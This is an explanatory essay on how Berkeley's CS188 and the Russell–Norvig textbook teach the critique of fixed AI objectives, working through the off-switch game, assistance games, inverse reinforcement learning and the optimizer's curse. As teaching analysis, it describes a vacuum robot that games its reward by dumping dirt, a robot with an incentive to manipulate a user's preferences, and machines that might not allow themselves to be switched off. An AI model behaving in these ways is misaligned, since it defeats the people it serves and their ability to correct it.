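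Giving the person more information can also make the assistant ask less often. In another version of the game, there are three operating systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the best policy is for the assistant always to ask. If she sees the whole number, the best policy is for it to run one of the two kinds of code without asking. She then knows enough to block the one disastrous combination and allow the others, but only if she can infer from being asked which kind of code the assistant has, so it must ask about only one kind.

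None of this makes the user worse off by the numbers in the table, since the best policy is by definition the one that gives her the highest average. It is worrying if the table omits something, such as the files she would have wanted to check before anyone deleted them. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. Still, a student who has just learned that uncertain machines defer should see this table next, because it shows with only a few averages that the conclusion depends on what the user and the machine each know.

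### Assistance games

In the off-switch game, Harriet makes one yes-or-no decision, but an assistance game lets her do more. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, lead author of *The Off-Switch Game*, described the general form in an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan. The two players, a person and an AI system, both try to achieve the person's goal, but only the person knows what it is. The system has to learn about it from what the person does. The simplest kind, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, adds a robot to an ordinary MDP and hides the reward from the robot.

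Chapter 18's example, which also appears in Russell's 2019 slides, is about paperclips and staples. Harriet makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie sees what she has made and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ dollars to Harriet and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Harriet knows θ, but Robbie starts out believing that it is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

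Suppose Robbie follows Harriet's lead, making 90 paperclips if she made two, 90 staples if she made two of those, and 50 of each if she made one of each. Her possible totals are:

- Two paperclips: 2θ + 90θ = 92θ
- Two staples: 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ)
- One of each: 1 + 50 = 51

Harriet should make two paperclips if 92θ is more than 51, which means θ is above 51/92, or about 0.554. She should make two staples if 92(1 − θ) is more than 51, which means θ is below about 0.446. She should make one of each if θ is between these two values.

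The remaining step is to check that Robbie should follow Harriet's lead. If she makes two paperclips, he can infer that θ is between 0.554 and 1, with an average of 0.777. Ninety paperclips are worth about $69.95 and 50 of each item are worth $50, so he should make 90 paperclips. If she makes one of each, θ averages 0.5, so 90 of either item would be worth only $45 and he should make 50 of each. The same reasoning applies if she makes two staples, with the items swapped. Neither player can gain by changing plan alone, so the two plans are an equilibrium.

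Russell sets θ at 0.49, so Harriet slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.02, rather than one of each, worth $1.00. But if she makes two staples, Robbie makes 90 more, and her total is 92 × 0.51 = $46.92. If she makes one of each, Robbie makes 50 of each, and her total is $51.00. She gives up two cents on her own items to signal to Robbie that she is nearly indifferent, and he understands this without their having agreed on a code.

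Most of the benefit in this game comes from Robbie's learning, and only a little from Harriet's teaching. If Robbie learned nothing and always made 50 of each, Harriet's total would average $51.50 over all values of θ. If she chose as though she were alone and Robbie drew the right conclusions, it would average $69.00. When she also chooses with Robbie in mind, the average is about $69.27. Teaching helps only when θ is near the middle of its range, as it is in Russell's example.

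In larger problems, teaching can matter more. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, found that having the person teach can be substantially more efficient than having the machine imitate, but that it can go badly wrong if the person and the machine interpret the signals differently. Suppose θ is 0.6 and Harriet makes one of each just to see whether the equipment works. Robbie takes this as indifference and makes 50 of each, so she gets $51.00 when she could have had $55.20.

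A worse problem arises if Robbie's model leaves out something that Harriet cares about. She might mind how much steel they use, and no value of θ can express that. Hadfield-Menell proves that if a robot learns from a person's orders but has an incomplete model of her preferences, it can keep making mistakes however many orders it sees.

Around the time he finished his doctorate, Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games are mainly a tool for analysis. He did not think building current systems as solutions to assistance games would do much on its own to reduce the risk of catastrophe, because the available methods could not track the right kinds of uncertainty in a system powerful enough to be dangerous. He expected more immediate benefits from other uses, such as helping a company aim its recommendations at more than clicks.

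### Inverse reinforcement learning

Robbie's inference from two paperclips to a high θ is a small example of inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm starts with behavior and works out which reward function would explain it.

Harriet can walk to work by the road, which takes 10 minutes, or through the park, which takes 14. Suppose each minute of walking lowers her utility by 1 unit, and Robbie assigns equal probability to two hypotheses: the park is worth 8 units to her, which makes it the better route by 4, or it is worth nothing, which makes it the worse route by 4. People aren't perfectly consistent, so Robbie uses the formula for unreliable decisions above, with the park's advantage as u and β = 4. Harriet would then take the park on 73% of mornings if she likes it and on 27% if she doesn't.

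On Monday she takes the park. By Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability in the light of evidence, the probability that she likes it is:

(0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

If she chooses the park again on Tuesday and Wednesday, the probability rises to 88% and then 95%, so Robbie learns about her preferences from what she does, without being told.

Robbie also has to decide how to use this knowledge. Hadfield-Menell gave Filan the example of a robot that watches someone wash their face and drink coffee in the morning. If the robot adopts the reward function it infers as its own, it will wash its own face and try to drink coffee. A helpful robot would have the coffee ready while the person is washing. He also pointed out that inverse reinforcement learning assumes people don't know the robot is watching. People who do know will often act differently to be more informative,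 as Harriet does when she makes one paperclip and one staple.

### Choices that are hard to interpret

The walk to work also shows why chapter 27 treats people's choices as an imperfect guide to their preferences. If workmen had closed the road that week, Harriet would have walked through the park whether or not she liked it. Robbie, unaware of the closure, would still become 95% sure that she liked the park, and more such mornings would increase its confidence. This is because the formula allows for Harriet's random slips but not for errors in Robbie's beliefs about her situation.

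People can also misjudge the machine. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, describe a household robot whose user asks for a cup of tea. The quickest plan is to use the stale leaves at the bottom of the cupboard. This meets the stated goal, but the user was hoping for good tea. The user then explains that the robot should fetch the ladder, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. The user doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders.

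The robot can't follow these instructions, but it can work out what result the user expects. In that result, the tea contains good leaves and the ladder is standing by the cupboard. The robot has to find out which of these facts the user cares about, with as few questions as possible. Asking whether the original goal was complete won't help much, because people leave out whatever they can't imagine going wrong. Mechergui and Sreedharan remark that nobody would think to specify that the tea should contain water.

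This example needs no probabilities or rewards. A goal is a list of facts that must be true at the end, and Mechergui and Sreedharan call a stated goal misaligned if some plan achieves it without achieving what the person really wants. They argue that researchers have put too much blame on reward functions, which are an awkward way to express wishes, since people can misstate even a simple goal by wrongly predicting what the machine will do.

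### Preferences that are inconsistent or in conflict

The off-switch game starts with a number u that describes what Harriet wants, but such a number may not exist. Suppose she prefers hotel A to hotel B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function can represent these preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. If Robbie asks her to compare two hotels and then compare the winner with the third, its choice depends on which pair it asks about first. It books C if it starts with A and B, and A if it starts with B and C.

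Russell lists other departures from the ideal. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguishes the self that lives through an experience from the self that remembers it, and the two may disagree about which of two holidays was better. People can also be nasty, and Russell proposes that machines should give no weight to preferences for other people's suffering, or to pride and envy. That rule is reasonable, but the designers would be fixing part of the objective in advance instead of letting the machine learn it from behavior.

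Different people's preferences conflict even when each person is consistent. Suppose Robbie works for Harriet, whose θ is 0.9, and for a colleague whose θ is 0.2. If the two count equally, the average θ is 0.55, and Robbie should make 50 of each, worth 50, rather than 90 paperclips, worth 49.5. If Harriet counts for 60%, the average is 0.62, and Robbie should make the 90 paperclips, which are now worth 55.8. Robbie knows both people's preferences exactly, but the best choice still depends on how much each person counts, which neither of them has specified.

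Russell cites a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that narrows the choice a little. If everyone has the same beliefs about the future, any policy that can't be improved for one person without harming another maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities, though the theorem doesn't specify the weights. Russell and two colleagues, Andrew Critch and Nishant Desai, showed that when people's beliefs differ, the weights have to shift over time towards those whose predictions come true. Russell also mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary being that gains so much from everything it receives that maximizing a simple sum of utilities would mean giving it everything.

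### Preferences that change

All the examples so far assume that Robbie's actions don't change Harriet's preferences. Suppose Robbie could persuade her to care only about paperclips, which would move θ from 0.49 to 1. Ninety paperclips would be worth $90 by her new preferences but $44.10 by her old ones, less than the $50 she would get from 50 of each. A robot that scores the outcome by her later preferences has a strong incentive to persuade her, while one that always uses her earlier preferences would ignore any genuine change of mind.

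*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends MDPs to situations like this by making the reward for each step also depend on the person's current preferences, which the machine's actions can change. The same step can therefore be good by one set of preferences and bad by another. The paper compares eight natural definitions of what an aligned machine should maximize. Each either allows undesirable influence in some cases or makes the machine too cautious to be practical.

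*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) goes further and objects to treating preferences as fixed targets for a machine to discover. It draws on decades of psychology and economics to argue that people form many of their preferences through interaction, including when they are asked about them. In a well-known experiment, people judged a medical treatment more favorably when they heard its survival rate than when they heard the matching death rate. This complicates the off-switch game, in which Robbie deals with its uncertainty by asking Harriet. If the wording of Robbie's question helps determine Harriet's answer, Robbie can't treat that answer as a measurement of some u that existed before it asked.

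Kanwal and Tran propose that designers should govern how systems influence preferences over time, for example by checking that people endorse the changes on reflection and that nobody has manipulated them. This seems to better describe what we should want from a system that people talk to every day. But someone still has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, and people will probably disagree about that as much as they do about objectives.

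### When students can follow each result

The textbook covers most of this material late, but much of it needs little preparation. The table lists the prerequisites for each piece and the earliest point a course could teach it.

| Material | What students need to know | Earliest point |
|---|---|---|
| The tea and the ladder | Goals and plans | After search |
| The off-switch game with numbers | Expected utility | After chance enters game trees |
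| The file-deletion table | Expected utility and the basic off-switch game | Straight after that game |
| Inconsistent and conflicting preferences | Utility functions | With the lecture on utilities |
| Paperclips and staples | Averages over part of a range, and equilibrium | After games and some probability |
| Harriet's walk to work | Bayes' rule | With probabilistic inference |
| Inverse reinforcement learning in general | MDPs | After MDPs |
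| Rewards that change | MDPs | After MDPs |
| Assistance games in general | Partially observable MDPs | End of the course, or a later one |

Russell and Song place the off-switch game after decision networks and the value of information, which shows students why the proof works. Those topics require several weeks of probability, but the numerical example doesn't need them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats Robbie's uncertainty as an opening move by Nature, which picks u at random. Students who have drawn game trees with chance nodes can draw this game's tree. In a course like George Mason's, an instructor could therefore teach the game with the first lecture on uncertainty and utilities, before MDPs.

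General assistance games are harder to fit into an introductory course. The usual solution method turns the game into a partially observable MDP, where the agent has to plan without seeing everything that matters, and θ is the part it can't see. Many first courses stop at ordinary MDPs, so their students would have to accept the general method without learning why it works.

A course mostly about machine learning can use another of Russell's examples, which needs only classification and loss functions. Programmers typically train an image classifier as if every error were equally bad, but labeling a person as a gorilla is far worse than confusing two breeds of dog. Russell suggests giving the classifier a range of possible losses for each kind of error. It would label the images that are safe to label under every loss in that range, output "don't know" for the rest, and request human answers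 about the cases where they would help most.

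## CS188 in spring 2021, taught by Stuart Russell and Dawn Song

In January 2021, less than a year after the fourth edition came out, Russell began teaching Berkeley's introductory course with the computer scientist Dawn Song. If the critique was going to shape any introductory course, it should have been this one. Russell and Song covered it at the start, in the middle of March and on the last day of the 37-lecture course. In between, students mostly learned to optimize objectives they were given.

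UC Berkeley's *Policies* for the course barred students from sharing recordings outside the class, so the slides are the main public evidence of what Russell and Song taught. One student's *CS 188: Intro to AI Lecture Notes*, which run from January 20 to April 30, record what that student thought worth writing down and sometimes include what the lecturers added aloud.

### The first lecture

The opening lecture starts with AI in films and the news, then turns to history. Russell and Song quote Aristotle, who imagined tools that could do their own work, "obeying or anticipating the will of others". Next they cover Charles Babbage's design for a universal machine, which they call a near miss; the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, where the field got its name; and the boom in deep learning since 2012. They then introduce the rational agent, which maximizes its expected utility, and illustrate it with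 Pac-Man.

The slides then present a quiz on what AI can do. Four of its 12 tasks form two pairs, each with a tidier and a messier version of the same job. One pair is driving along a curving mountain road and driving along Telegraph Avenue, a busy street in Berkeley. The other is buying a week's groceries on the web and buying them at Berkeley Bowl, a local supermarket. The slides don't connect these pairs with the critique, but the pairs are good preparation for it because Russell thinks objectives become hard to write down when machines leave tidy settings.

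Russell and Song begin the part on the future optimistically. They say researchers want to create intelligent systems, "the more intelligent, the better", and put the present value of human-level AI at $13,500 trillion or more. They add that it might help people avoid war and even achieve immortality. Then they ask "What if we succeed?", a question that also appears in the textbook's first edition, and show Turing's prediction that machines will take control.

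Their next slide is titled "What's bad about better AI?" Their answer is that AI may be "incredibly good at achieving something other than what we really want". They blame the assumption of a fixed, known utility and distinguish intelligent machines from beneficial ones. They finish with the three principles of the new model and present the standard model as a special case of it.

Russell had used much of this ending before. In his 2019 talk, he gave the $13,500 trillion figure and asked what was bad about better AI. Another of his talks, published by MIRI, has nearly the same bullet points, but there he complained only that AI and its neighboring fields take utility to be "exogenously specified". The lecture adds that they take it to be fixed and known. This makes the complaint more accurate, because the objective in the new model still comes from outside the machine.

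The student wrote down the complaint about utility, the definition of a beneficial machine and the three principles, but not Turing's warning or the remark about the special case. That remark is easy to miss, but it is the only explanation of why the course begins by questioning fixed objectives and then uses them for three months.

### A vacuum cleaner that makes work for itself

The lecture on agents and environments included a small example of a bad objective, in which a robot vacuum cleaner earns one point for each square it cleans. The student noted that this rewards the robot for dumping dirt and cleaning it up again. The better measure gives one point for each clean square at each time step.

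Suppose there is one dirty square and ten time steps, and each cleaning or dumping takes one step. A robot that cleans the square once and stops earns one point under the original measure, while a robot that alternates between cleaning and dumping earns five. Under the better measure, the first robot earns ten points and the second still earns five.

A designer working within the standard model deals with a bad objective by noticing the loophole and writing a better measure. That works here because the robot can do only a few things. The better measure still leaves out the noise the robot makes at night, but a student who has seen only this example could reasonably conclude that careful designers can solve the problem.

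A few days later, the class listed the features of a problem that affect how to design an agent. The student recorded "Known perf measure" along with whether the agent can see everything and whether chance plays a part. So the course treated an unknown objective as one way problems can differ, although most of the methods that followed were for problems where the objective is known.

### The theorem behind expected utility

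In the 21st lecture, *Rational Decisions*, on March 12, Russell and Song asked where utilities come from, how we know they exist and why it makes sense to average them. The lecture justifies the framework whose usual application they had questioned in January.

Russell and Song begin by explaining why an agent needs numbers and not just a ranking of outcomes. Suppose one move leads to an outcome worth 0 or 40 and another leads to 20 or 30. A cautious player who assumes the worst compares 0 with 20 and picks the second move. If the designer squares all the scores, the player compares 0 with 400 and still picks the second move. Now suppose the two outcomes of each move are equally likely and the player compares averages. The original scores average 20 and 25, which favors the second move. The squared scores average 800 and 650, which favors the first, even though squaring doesn't change the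 ranking of the four outcomes.

This makes a designer's job harder than the word "objective" suggests. When an agent faces uncertain outcomes, the designer has to specify how much worse an injury is than a delay, not just that it is worse.

Russell and Song then list five conditions on preferences. A lottery here means any situation with uncertain outcomes, such as a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of B.

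- **Orderability:** the agent prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if B is between A and C in its preferences, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Substitutability:** if it is indifferent between A and B, it doesn't mind which of them a lottery contains.
- **Monotonicity:** if it prefers A to B, it prefers whichever lottery gives the higher chance of A.

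They defend transitivity with the example of an agent whose preferences are circular, like Harriet's among the three hotels. If the agent has C, it will pay a cent to swap it for B, another cent to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. It then has C again but is three cents poorer, and anyone who keeps offering these trades can take all its money.

According to a theorem that Russell and Song credit to Frank Ramsey in 1931 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, an agent that meets these conditions acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function U. The slides state the theorem without deriving it, but the idea of the proof is simple:

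1. Give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0.
2. By continuity, any outcome in between is as good as some lottery with probability p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. Let p be its utility.
3. By substitutability, replace every outcome in a complicated lottery with its matching simple lottery. What remains is an overall chance of the best outcome, and this chance is the average of the utilities, weighted by their probabilities.
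4. By monotonicity, the agent prefers the lottery where this chance is highest.

The proof also assumes that the agent cares only about the overall chances and not about how many stages of luck produce them.

The lecture uses ice cream as an example. A single scoop is safe, while a double may fall ("Oops") or survive ("Whew!"). Suppose someone gives the double a utility of 1 if it survives and 0 if it falls, and thinks a single scoop is as good as a double with a 70% chance of surviving. The single then has a utility of 0.7. If doubles fall 40% of the time, buying one has an expected utility of 0.6, so this person should buy the single.

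None of this contradicts the first lecture. The theorem implies that a person with consistent preferences has a utility function, but not that a machine knows it. Assistance games use the same mathematics, because their hidden quantity is a human utility function. The first lecture does conflict with another line on the slides, "We hard-wire utilities and let behaviors emerge", which fairly summarizes the standard model.

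After that line, Russell and Song ask why we don't let agents pick their own utilities, and why we don't prescribe behaviors instead. Both are bad ideas, because an agent free to choose its utilities could give every outcome the top score and do nothing, and a designer who prescribed behavior would have to foresee every situation. But this slide would have been a good place to mention the alternative from January, in which the machine learns the utilities from people.

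### Measuring human utilities

The theorem also suggests a way to measure what people want. An interviewer asks a person to compare an outcome with a lottery between the best possible prize and the worst possible catastrophe, then adjusts the probability of winning the prize until the person is indifferent between the two. That probability is the outcome's utility.

Russell and Song's example compares paying $50 with a one-in-a-million chance of instant death. If a million people would each pay at most $50 to avoid that risk, together they would pay $50 million to prevent one death on average. A designer who doesn't know how heavily a self-driving car should weigh injuries could get a number this way.

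But the interviewer can only ask about outcomes that someone has thought of. The owner of the household robot that cooked the cat could have given a utility for that outcome if anyone had asked. The method also assumes that people give consistent answers to strange questions about tiny risks.

Choices alone also can't show whether one person wants something more than another person does. A person's choices stay the same if we multiply all their utilities by ten, or add 100 to each, so we can't tell from them whether Harriet wants paperclips more than her colleague wants staples. This is why Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how to weight different people's utilities.

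Russell and Song explain that money isn't a utility function. They ask what a student would pay for a ticket with a 50% chance of $10,000 and a 50% chance of nothing. On average, the ticket pays $5,000. Suppose the student's utility is the square root of the amount won. The ticket's expected utility is then 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, the same as the utility of a guaranteed $2,500. A machine told to maximize the student's money would pay up to $5,000 for a ticket worth only $2,500 to the student.

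### The optimizer's curse

The lecture closes with the case where an agent has only estimates of how good its options are. For example, an investor might ask an unbiased expert to assess several investments, then pick the one with the highest estimate. The expert is right on average about each investment, but the chosen one will usually turn out worse than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* and traced it to selection, because the option that looks best is likely to be one whose estimate is too high.

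Suppose every investment has a true value of 0 and each estimate is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With one investment, the estimate averages 0, so there is no bias. With two, the gap between the estimates averages 2/√π, or about 1.13, and the higher estimate averages half that, or about 0.56.

With three investments, the distance between the lowest and highest estimates is always half the sum of the three gaps between pairs. It therefore averages 3 × 1.13 / 2, or about 1.69, and by symmetry the highest estimate averages half of that, about 0.85. For more investments, the calculation needs an integral or a simulation.

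The highest estimate is too high unless every estimate is below zero, so for k investments the chance that it is too high is 1 − (1/2)^k.

| Number of investments | Average of the highest estimate | Chance that it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 87.5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 99.9% |
| 30 | 2.04 | Almost 100% |

The textbook included this example well before the fourth edition. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes it from the third edition, with the same figures of about 0.85 for 3 options and about 2 for 30.

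Russell and Song mention mutual funds, drug trials, scientific papers and auctions as places where the curse matters. They don't mention machines with faulty objectives, though the curse is the closest the lecture comes to an argument about them. A machine with errors in its utility function will tend to choose actions that the errors make look good, and a machine that can search more actions will find bigger errors.

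In the example itself, though, the investor ends up disappointed but no worse off, because every choice was worth 0. The curse does harm only when it leads the investor to pass up something better. Suppose a safe investment is known to be worth 1, and the others are still worth 0 with noisy estimates. With one worthless investment, its estimate is higher than the safe one's value 16% of the time. With ten, at least one estimate is higher 82% of the time, and with 30, more than 99%. So the investor does worse as the number of worthless options grows, which is close to Russell's claim that a wrong objective does more harm in a more capable machine.

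Smith and Winkler propose using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with the investor's prior belief. Suppose the investor starts out believing that the true values of the risky investments also follow N(0,1). Each estimate is then as unreliable as that belief, so the correction halves it. A worthless investment now needs an estimate above 2 to beat the safe one. With ten worthless investments, the investor mistakenly picks one of them over the safe one about 21% of the time, down from 82%.

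The remaining mistakes come from the starting belief, which allowed for more good investments than there were. Readers raised this difficulty in comments on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, and one wrote that it wasn't obvious what starting belief to use. A designer in the new model has the same problem when choosing the machine's initial probabilities for what people want.

### The off switch in the middle of March

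Three days later, Russell and Song covered decision networks and the value of information, and ended their slides with the off-switch game. They told students that the assumption that we can write down our exact preferences for a machine "is false". They repeated the same slides on March 17 in *Markov Decision Processes*, and the student's notes cover the topic only under that date, so the class may have run out of time on the 15th. The student summarized the game by saying that a person will let the robot act only if the utility is above zero. This is the central step of the proof, but the notes leave out the values of 10 for acting and 18 for waiting.

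In the same lecture on March 17, Russell and Song defined a Markov decision process, and the definition includes a reward for every transition. The slides mention no uncertainty about this reward. They do justify adding up rewards over time, by assuming that preferences are stationary. This means that if an agent prefers one sequence of rewards to another, it still prefers it when the same extra reward comes before both. Under this assumption, Russell and Song state, there is only one way to define utility:

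r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward at the next step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 received two steps from now is worth 0.81 now.

The assumption is convenient, but it rules out some ordinary human preferences. Someone may feel that a quarrel on the last day of a holiday spoils the happy days before it. No fixed set of daily rewards can represent this, because the value of the earlier days depends on how the holiday ended. Russell returned to such preferences only in the final lecture, as a research problem.

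### The last lectures

Moritz Hardt, who studies fairness in machine learning, gave a guest lecture on April 26 that also dealt with choosing objectives. The student recorded one possible rule, that an algorithm should accept the same proportion of applicants from each group, and a warning that this rule still allows unfair practices. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and half of each group would repay a loan. The bank could choose the 50 good borrowers in one group and pick 50 people at random from the other. This would satisfy the rule, but about half the loans in the second group would go to people who wouldn't repay. Hardt also explained that some measures of fairness are incompatible, so someone has to choose between them.

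Russell gave the fullest account of the critique in *The Future of AI* on April 30, the last day of lectures. He first criticized deep learning and described a probabilistic system that monitors earthquakes and nuclear tests. He then covered the standard model, King Midas, the social media example, assistance games and the off switch. Much of this closely follows a public talk he gave in September 2020.

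He summed up the contrast in two slogans. In the standard model, smarter AI leads to a worse outcome, and in the new model it leads to a better one. The second slogan and the slide on the off switch leave out the conditions these results depend on.

The student's notes for this lecture include points that are not in the text of the slides. The student wrote that a given reward function is fine for an artificially defined game like chess but that one is hard to define for driving, so Russell evidently made the textbook's comparison aloud.

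The slide "Rebuild AI on a New Foundation" was probably the most useful one for a student looking back over the term. Russell went through the main areas of AI, from search to reinforcement learning, and listed the goal, cost, loss or reward that each takes as known.

Reinforcement learning may have confused students here. Eleven days earlier, the student had written that what was new in reinforcement learning was not knowing the rewards in advance. This is different from uncertainty about the objective, though the two sound similar. A reinforcement learning agent discovers its rewards by acting and treats each number it receives as exactly what it should maximize, whereas in the new model, a number that a person sends is only evidence of what the person wants.

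Russell also answered objections. He recounted an exchange in which someone from "FB", presumably Facebook, told him that one would have to be extremely stupid to deploy a powerful system with the wrong objective. Russell suggested clickthrough as an example. The person replied that the company had stopped using it as the sole objective a couple of years before, because it was the wrong objective. The story supports Russell's view that capable companies deploy bad objectives, though in this case the company also noticed the problem and changed the objective.

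Russell ended his summary by saying that this work "isn't 'AI safety' or 'AI Ethics', it's AI". By that standard, the course had kept the critique somewhat separate, since he named the assumption behind each unit on the last day, after students had learned the methods.

### What counted toward the grade

According to UC Berkeley, programming projects counted for 25% of the grade, electronic homework for 10%, written homework for 10%, the midterm for 20% and the final exam for 35%. Students could also gain up to 1% for participation, including questions in lectures or on the online forum.

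The midterm was on March 10, two days before the lecture on rational decisions. It could have included a question about the first lecture, but it came too early to cover the optimizer's curse or the off-switch game. The final exam on May 12 came after all the material, including assistance games. Later written homework could also have included such questions, since it was meant to reinforce the concepts that students would see on exams.

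It isn't clear whether any homework or exam question tested the critique, though one would have been easy to write. A computer graded the projects and electronic homework, which made up 35% of the grade, and it could have checked the value of waiting in the off-switch game as easily as the cost of a path. Without such a question, a student could have earned full marks while treating the critique as an aside.

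### CS188 before 2021

For most of the previous decade, the course's definition of rationality took goals as given. In his first lecture in spring 2012, Pieter Abbeel defined "rational" as "maximally achieving pre-defined goals" and suggested "Computational Rationality" as a better title for the course. The course pages for fall 2016 and spring 2017 and UC Berkeley's *Course Policies* (2018) promised agents that could optimize arbitrary reward structures. These pages also told students that they didn't need a textbook and that the lectures wouldn't necessarily follow Russell and Norvig's, so many students may never have seen the warning in its third edition.

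The first sign of a change is in spring 2018. Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine kept the phrase about pre-defined goals in their opening lecture, but they included a slide about Russell's center, CHAI. They also described interaction between people and AI as "very open" and contrasted problems that have a clear utility function with problems where it is "not so clear". Dragan had co-written *The Off-Switch Game* two years earlier, so she knew the argument well, but the slides don't include the proposal that a machine should be uncertain about its objective.

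By summer 2019, the opening lecture used more of Russell's language. Aditya Baradwaj and Brijen Thananjeyan defined machine intelligence in the same words he had used in his talk that February. They also listed what control theory, economics, operations research and statistics each optimize. In 2021 this comparison was part of a complaint, but in 2019 it led to the neutral conclusion that AI is roughly the study of "computational rational agents". Their outline ended with the question "will robots take over the world?", so they may have raised the dangers in class.

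By January 2021, the opening lecture included the complete argument, with the new model and its three principles, but this didn't become permanent. Dragan and Abbeel taught the course that fall and again defined rationality as achieving pre-defined goals.

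## CS188 in fall 2021 and the terms since

Four months after Russell's last lecture, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel started teaching CS188. Both had helped write *The Off-Switch Game*, so they knew the case against fixed objectives well. But in the slides for their first lecture and their last two, they gave it much less space than Russell and Song had. Related ideas came up as a problem in robotics and as a topic in ethics.

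### The opening lecture

Dragan seems to have given the first lecture, since the instruction on one slide is for students with a problem to talk to "me/Pieter". Dragan and Abbeel kept the old definition of rationality as achieving pre-defined goals. They put the words "Maximize Your Expected Utility" on five slides in a row, perhaps as steps in an animation, and again on the last slide. They also told students that the course would teach them to recognize when an existing technique can solve a new problem. On this view, a problem comes with an objective, and the student chooses the method.

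The slogan is compatible with the new model, where machines also maximize expected utility. The word "pre-defined" conflicts with Russell's critique because it implies that someone has fully specified the goal before the machine starts work.

Dragan and Abbeel did promise to discuss what people should and shouldn't worry about, and how to fix the things they should worry about. In January, Russell and Song had answered a similar question with the three principles of the new model. The fall slides contain no written answer. Several are only pictures, and the recordings went to bDrive, the university's file storage, so the public record doesn't show what Dragan told the class. She may well have talked about objectives. In her 2018 lecture with Sergey Levine, she had contrasted clear utility functions with less clear ones, and in fall 2021 a slide headed "Human-AI Interaction" came at about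 the same point.

Students couldn't count on the textbook to fill the gap. Dragan and Abbeel recommended Russell and Norvig's book but didn't require it, and warned that the lectures wouldn't necessarily follow it. They also said that students who mainly wanted to compete for AI jobs would be better off in two other courses. CS188 was meant to teach students how to design rational agents, so the definition of "rational" mattered more than it would in a machine learning course.

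### A helicopter without a reward

The second-to-last lecture, on games and robotics, came closer to the critique than the first. Abbeel's slides begin with programs that play Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft, where the rules define winning. They then turn to a robotic helicopter, one of Abbeel's research projects, and describe its flight as a Markov decision process. The state is the helicopter's position and orientation and how fast each is changing. The actions are four controls for the rotors, and the transitions include random noise. Abbeel asks whether the class can solve the problem yet, and they can't because it still has no reward.

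To make a helicopter hover, a designer can penalize it for drifting from a chosen point. A flip is harder because the designer has to specify the helicopter's position and angle at every moment. The slides suggest writing this trajectory by hand, then show a video of the attempt, which has the word "bad" in its file name.

Abbeel and his colleagues solved the problem by having skilled pilots demonstrate the maneuvers. No single flight was perfect, so they treated each one as a noisy observation of a hidden trajectory that the pilot was aiming for. They also had to align flights that ran at different speeds. Suppose the helicopter's height at four successive moments is 10, 14, 10 and 10 meters in one flight, and 10, 10, 14 and 10 in another. Averaging them moment by moment gives 10, 12, 12 and 10, a lower, flatter hop than in either flight. If the algorithm lines up the two peaks first, the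 average keeps the peak of 14.

The helicopter example covers about half of Russell's argument. The designers couldn't write down the objective, so they had the machine infer it from human behavior. But once the algorithm has settled on a trajectory, the helicopter follows it as a fixed objective and never checks whether the pilot wanted something else.

That is reasonable for aerobatics, where anyone can see when a bad trajectory produces a bad flip. Russell is more worried about a machine that does the wrong task very well. A student who saw only the helicopter example could conclude that an unknown reward is an engineering obstacle that enough good demonstrations will remove.

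### Ethics as a research frontier

Abbeel gave the final lecture alone. He presented three research frontiers: deep unsupervised learning (training neural networks on unlabeled data), AI for science, and AI and ethics. Under "Also," he gave one line to human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, in which people guide the program as it learns. This was the topic closest to the new model.

Abbeel's reasons for studying ethics were that AI systems make decisions on a large scale and that flaws or malicious use could do people significant harm. He left open who is responsible and how to diagnose and prevent such problems. His five topics were disinformation, bias and fairness, privacy and surveillance, metrics, and algorithmic colonialism. In algorithmic colonialism, companies from one country deploy technology in many others and extract data and profits with little awareness of local culture.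 He credited most of this material to Rachel Thomas of the University of San Francisco, who teaches a course on AI ethics.

Early in the lecture, Abbeel showed an argument that recycling is bad for the world, generated by OpenAI's language model GPT-2, to illustrate how well a program can write after learning to predict the next word. Later he showed the same passage as an example of how AI can help spread disinformation.

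Disinformation is mostly a different problem from the one Russell describes. If a propagandist asks for a false article about recycling and gets a persuasive one, the machine has met its user's objective, and the article harms other people. Making the machine less certain of what the propagandist wants would not help those people.

Bias is closer to the critique, because it can follow directly from an incomplete objective. One of Abbeel's examples was *Gender Shades*, a study of how well commercial programs classify faces by gender. Suppose a developer trains such a program to minimize its average error, and 90% of the training photos show people from one group. An error rate of 1% for that group and 30% for everyone else gives an average of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%. The developer may be satisfied with this average, because the objective doesn't include how errors are distributed between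 the groups.

Abbeel also said that people are more likely to assume that an algorithm is objective or free of errors than to assume this of a human decision maker, and that organizations are more likely to use algorithms without an appeals process. Appeals are relevant to Russell's argument too, since they are one way for people to tell a system's owners, while it is running, that it is pursuing the wrong objective.

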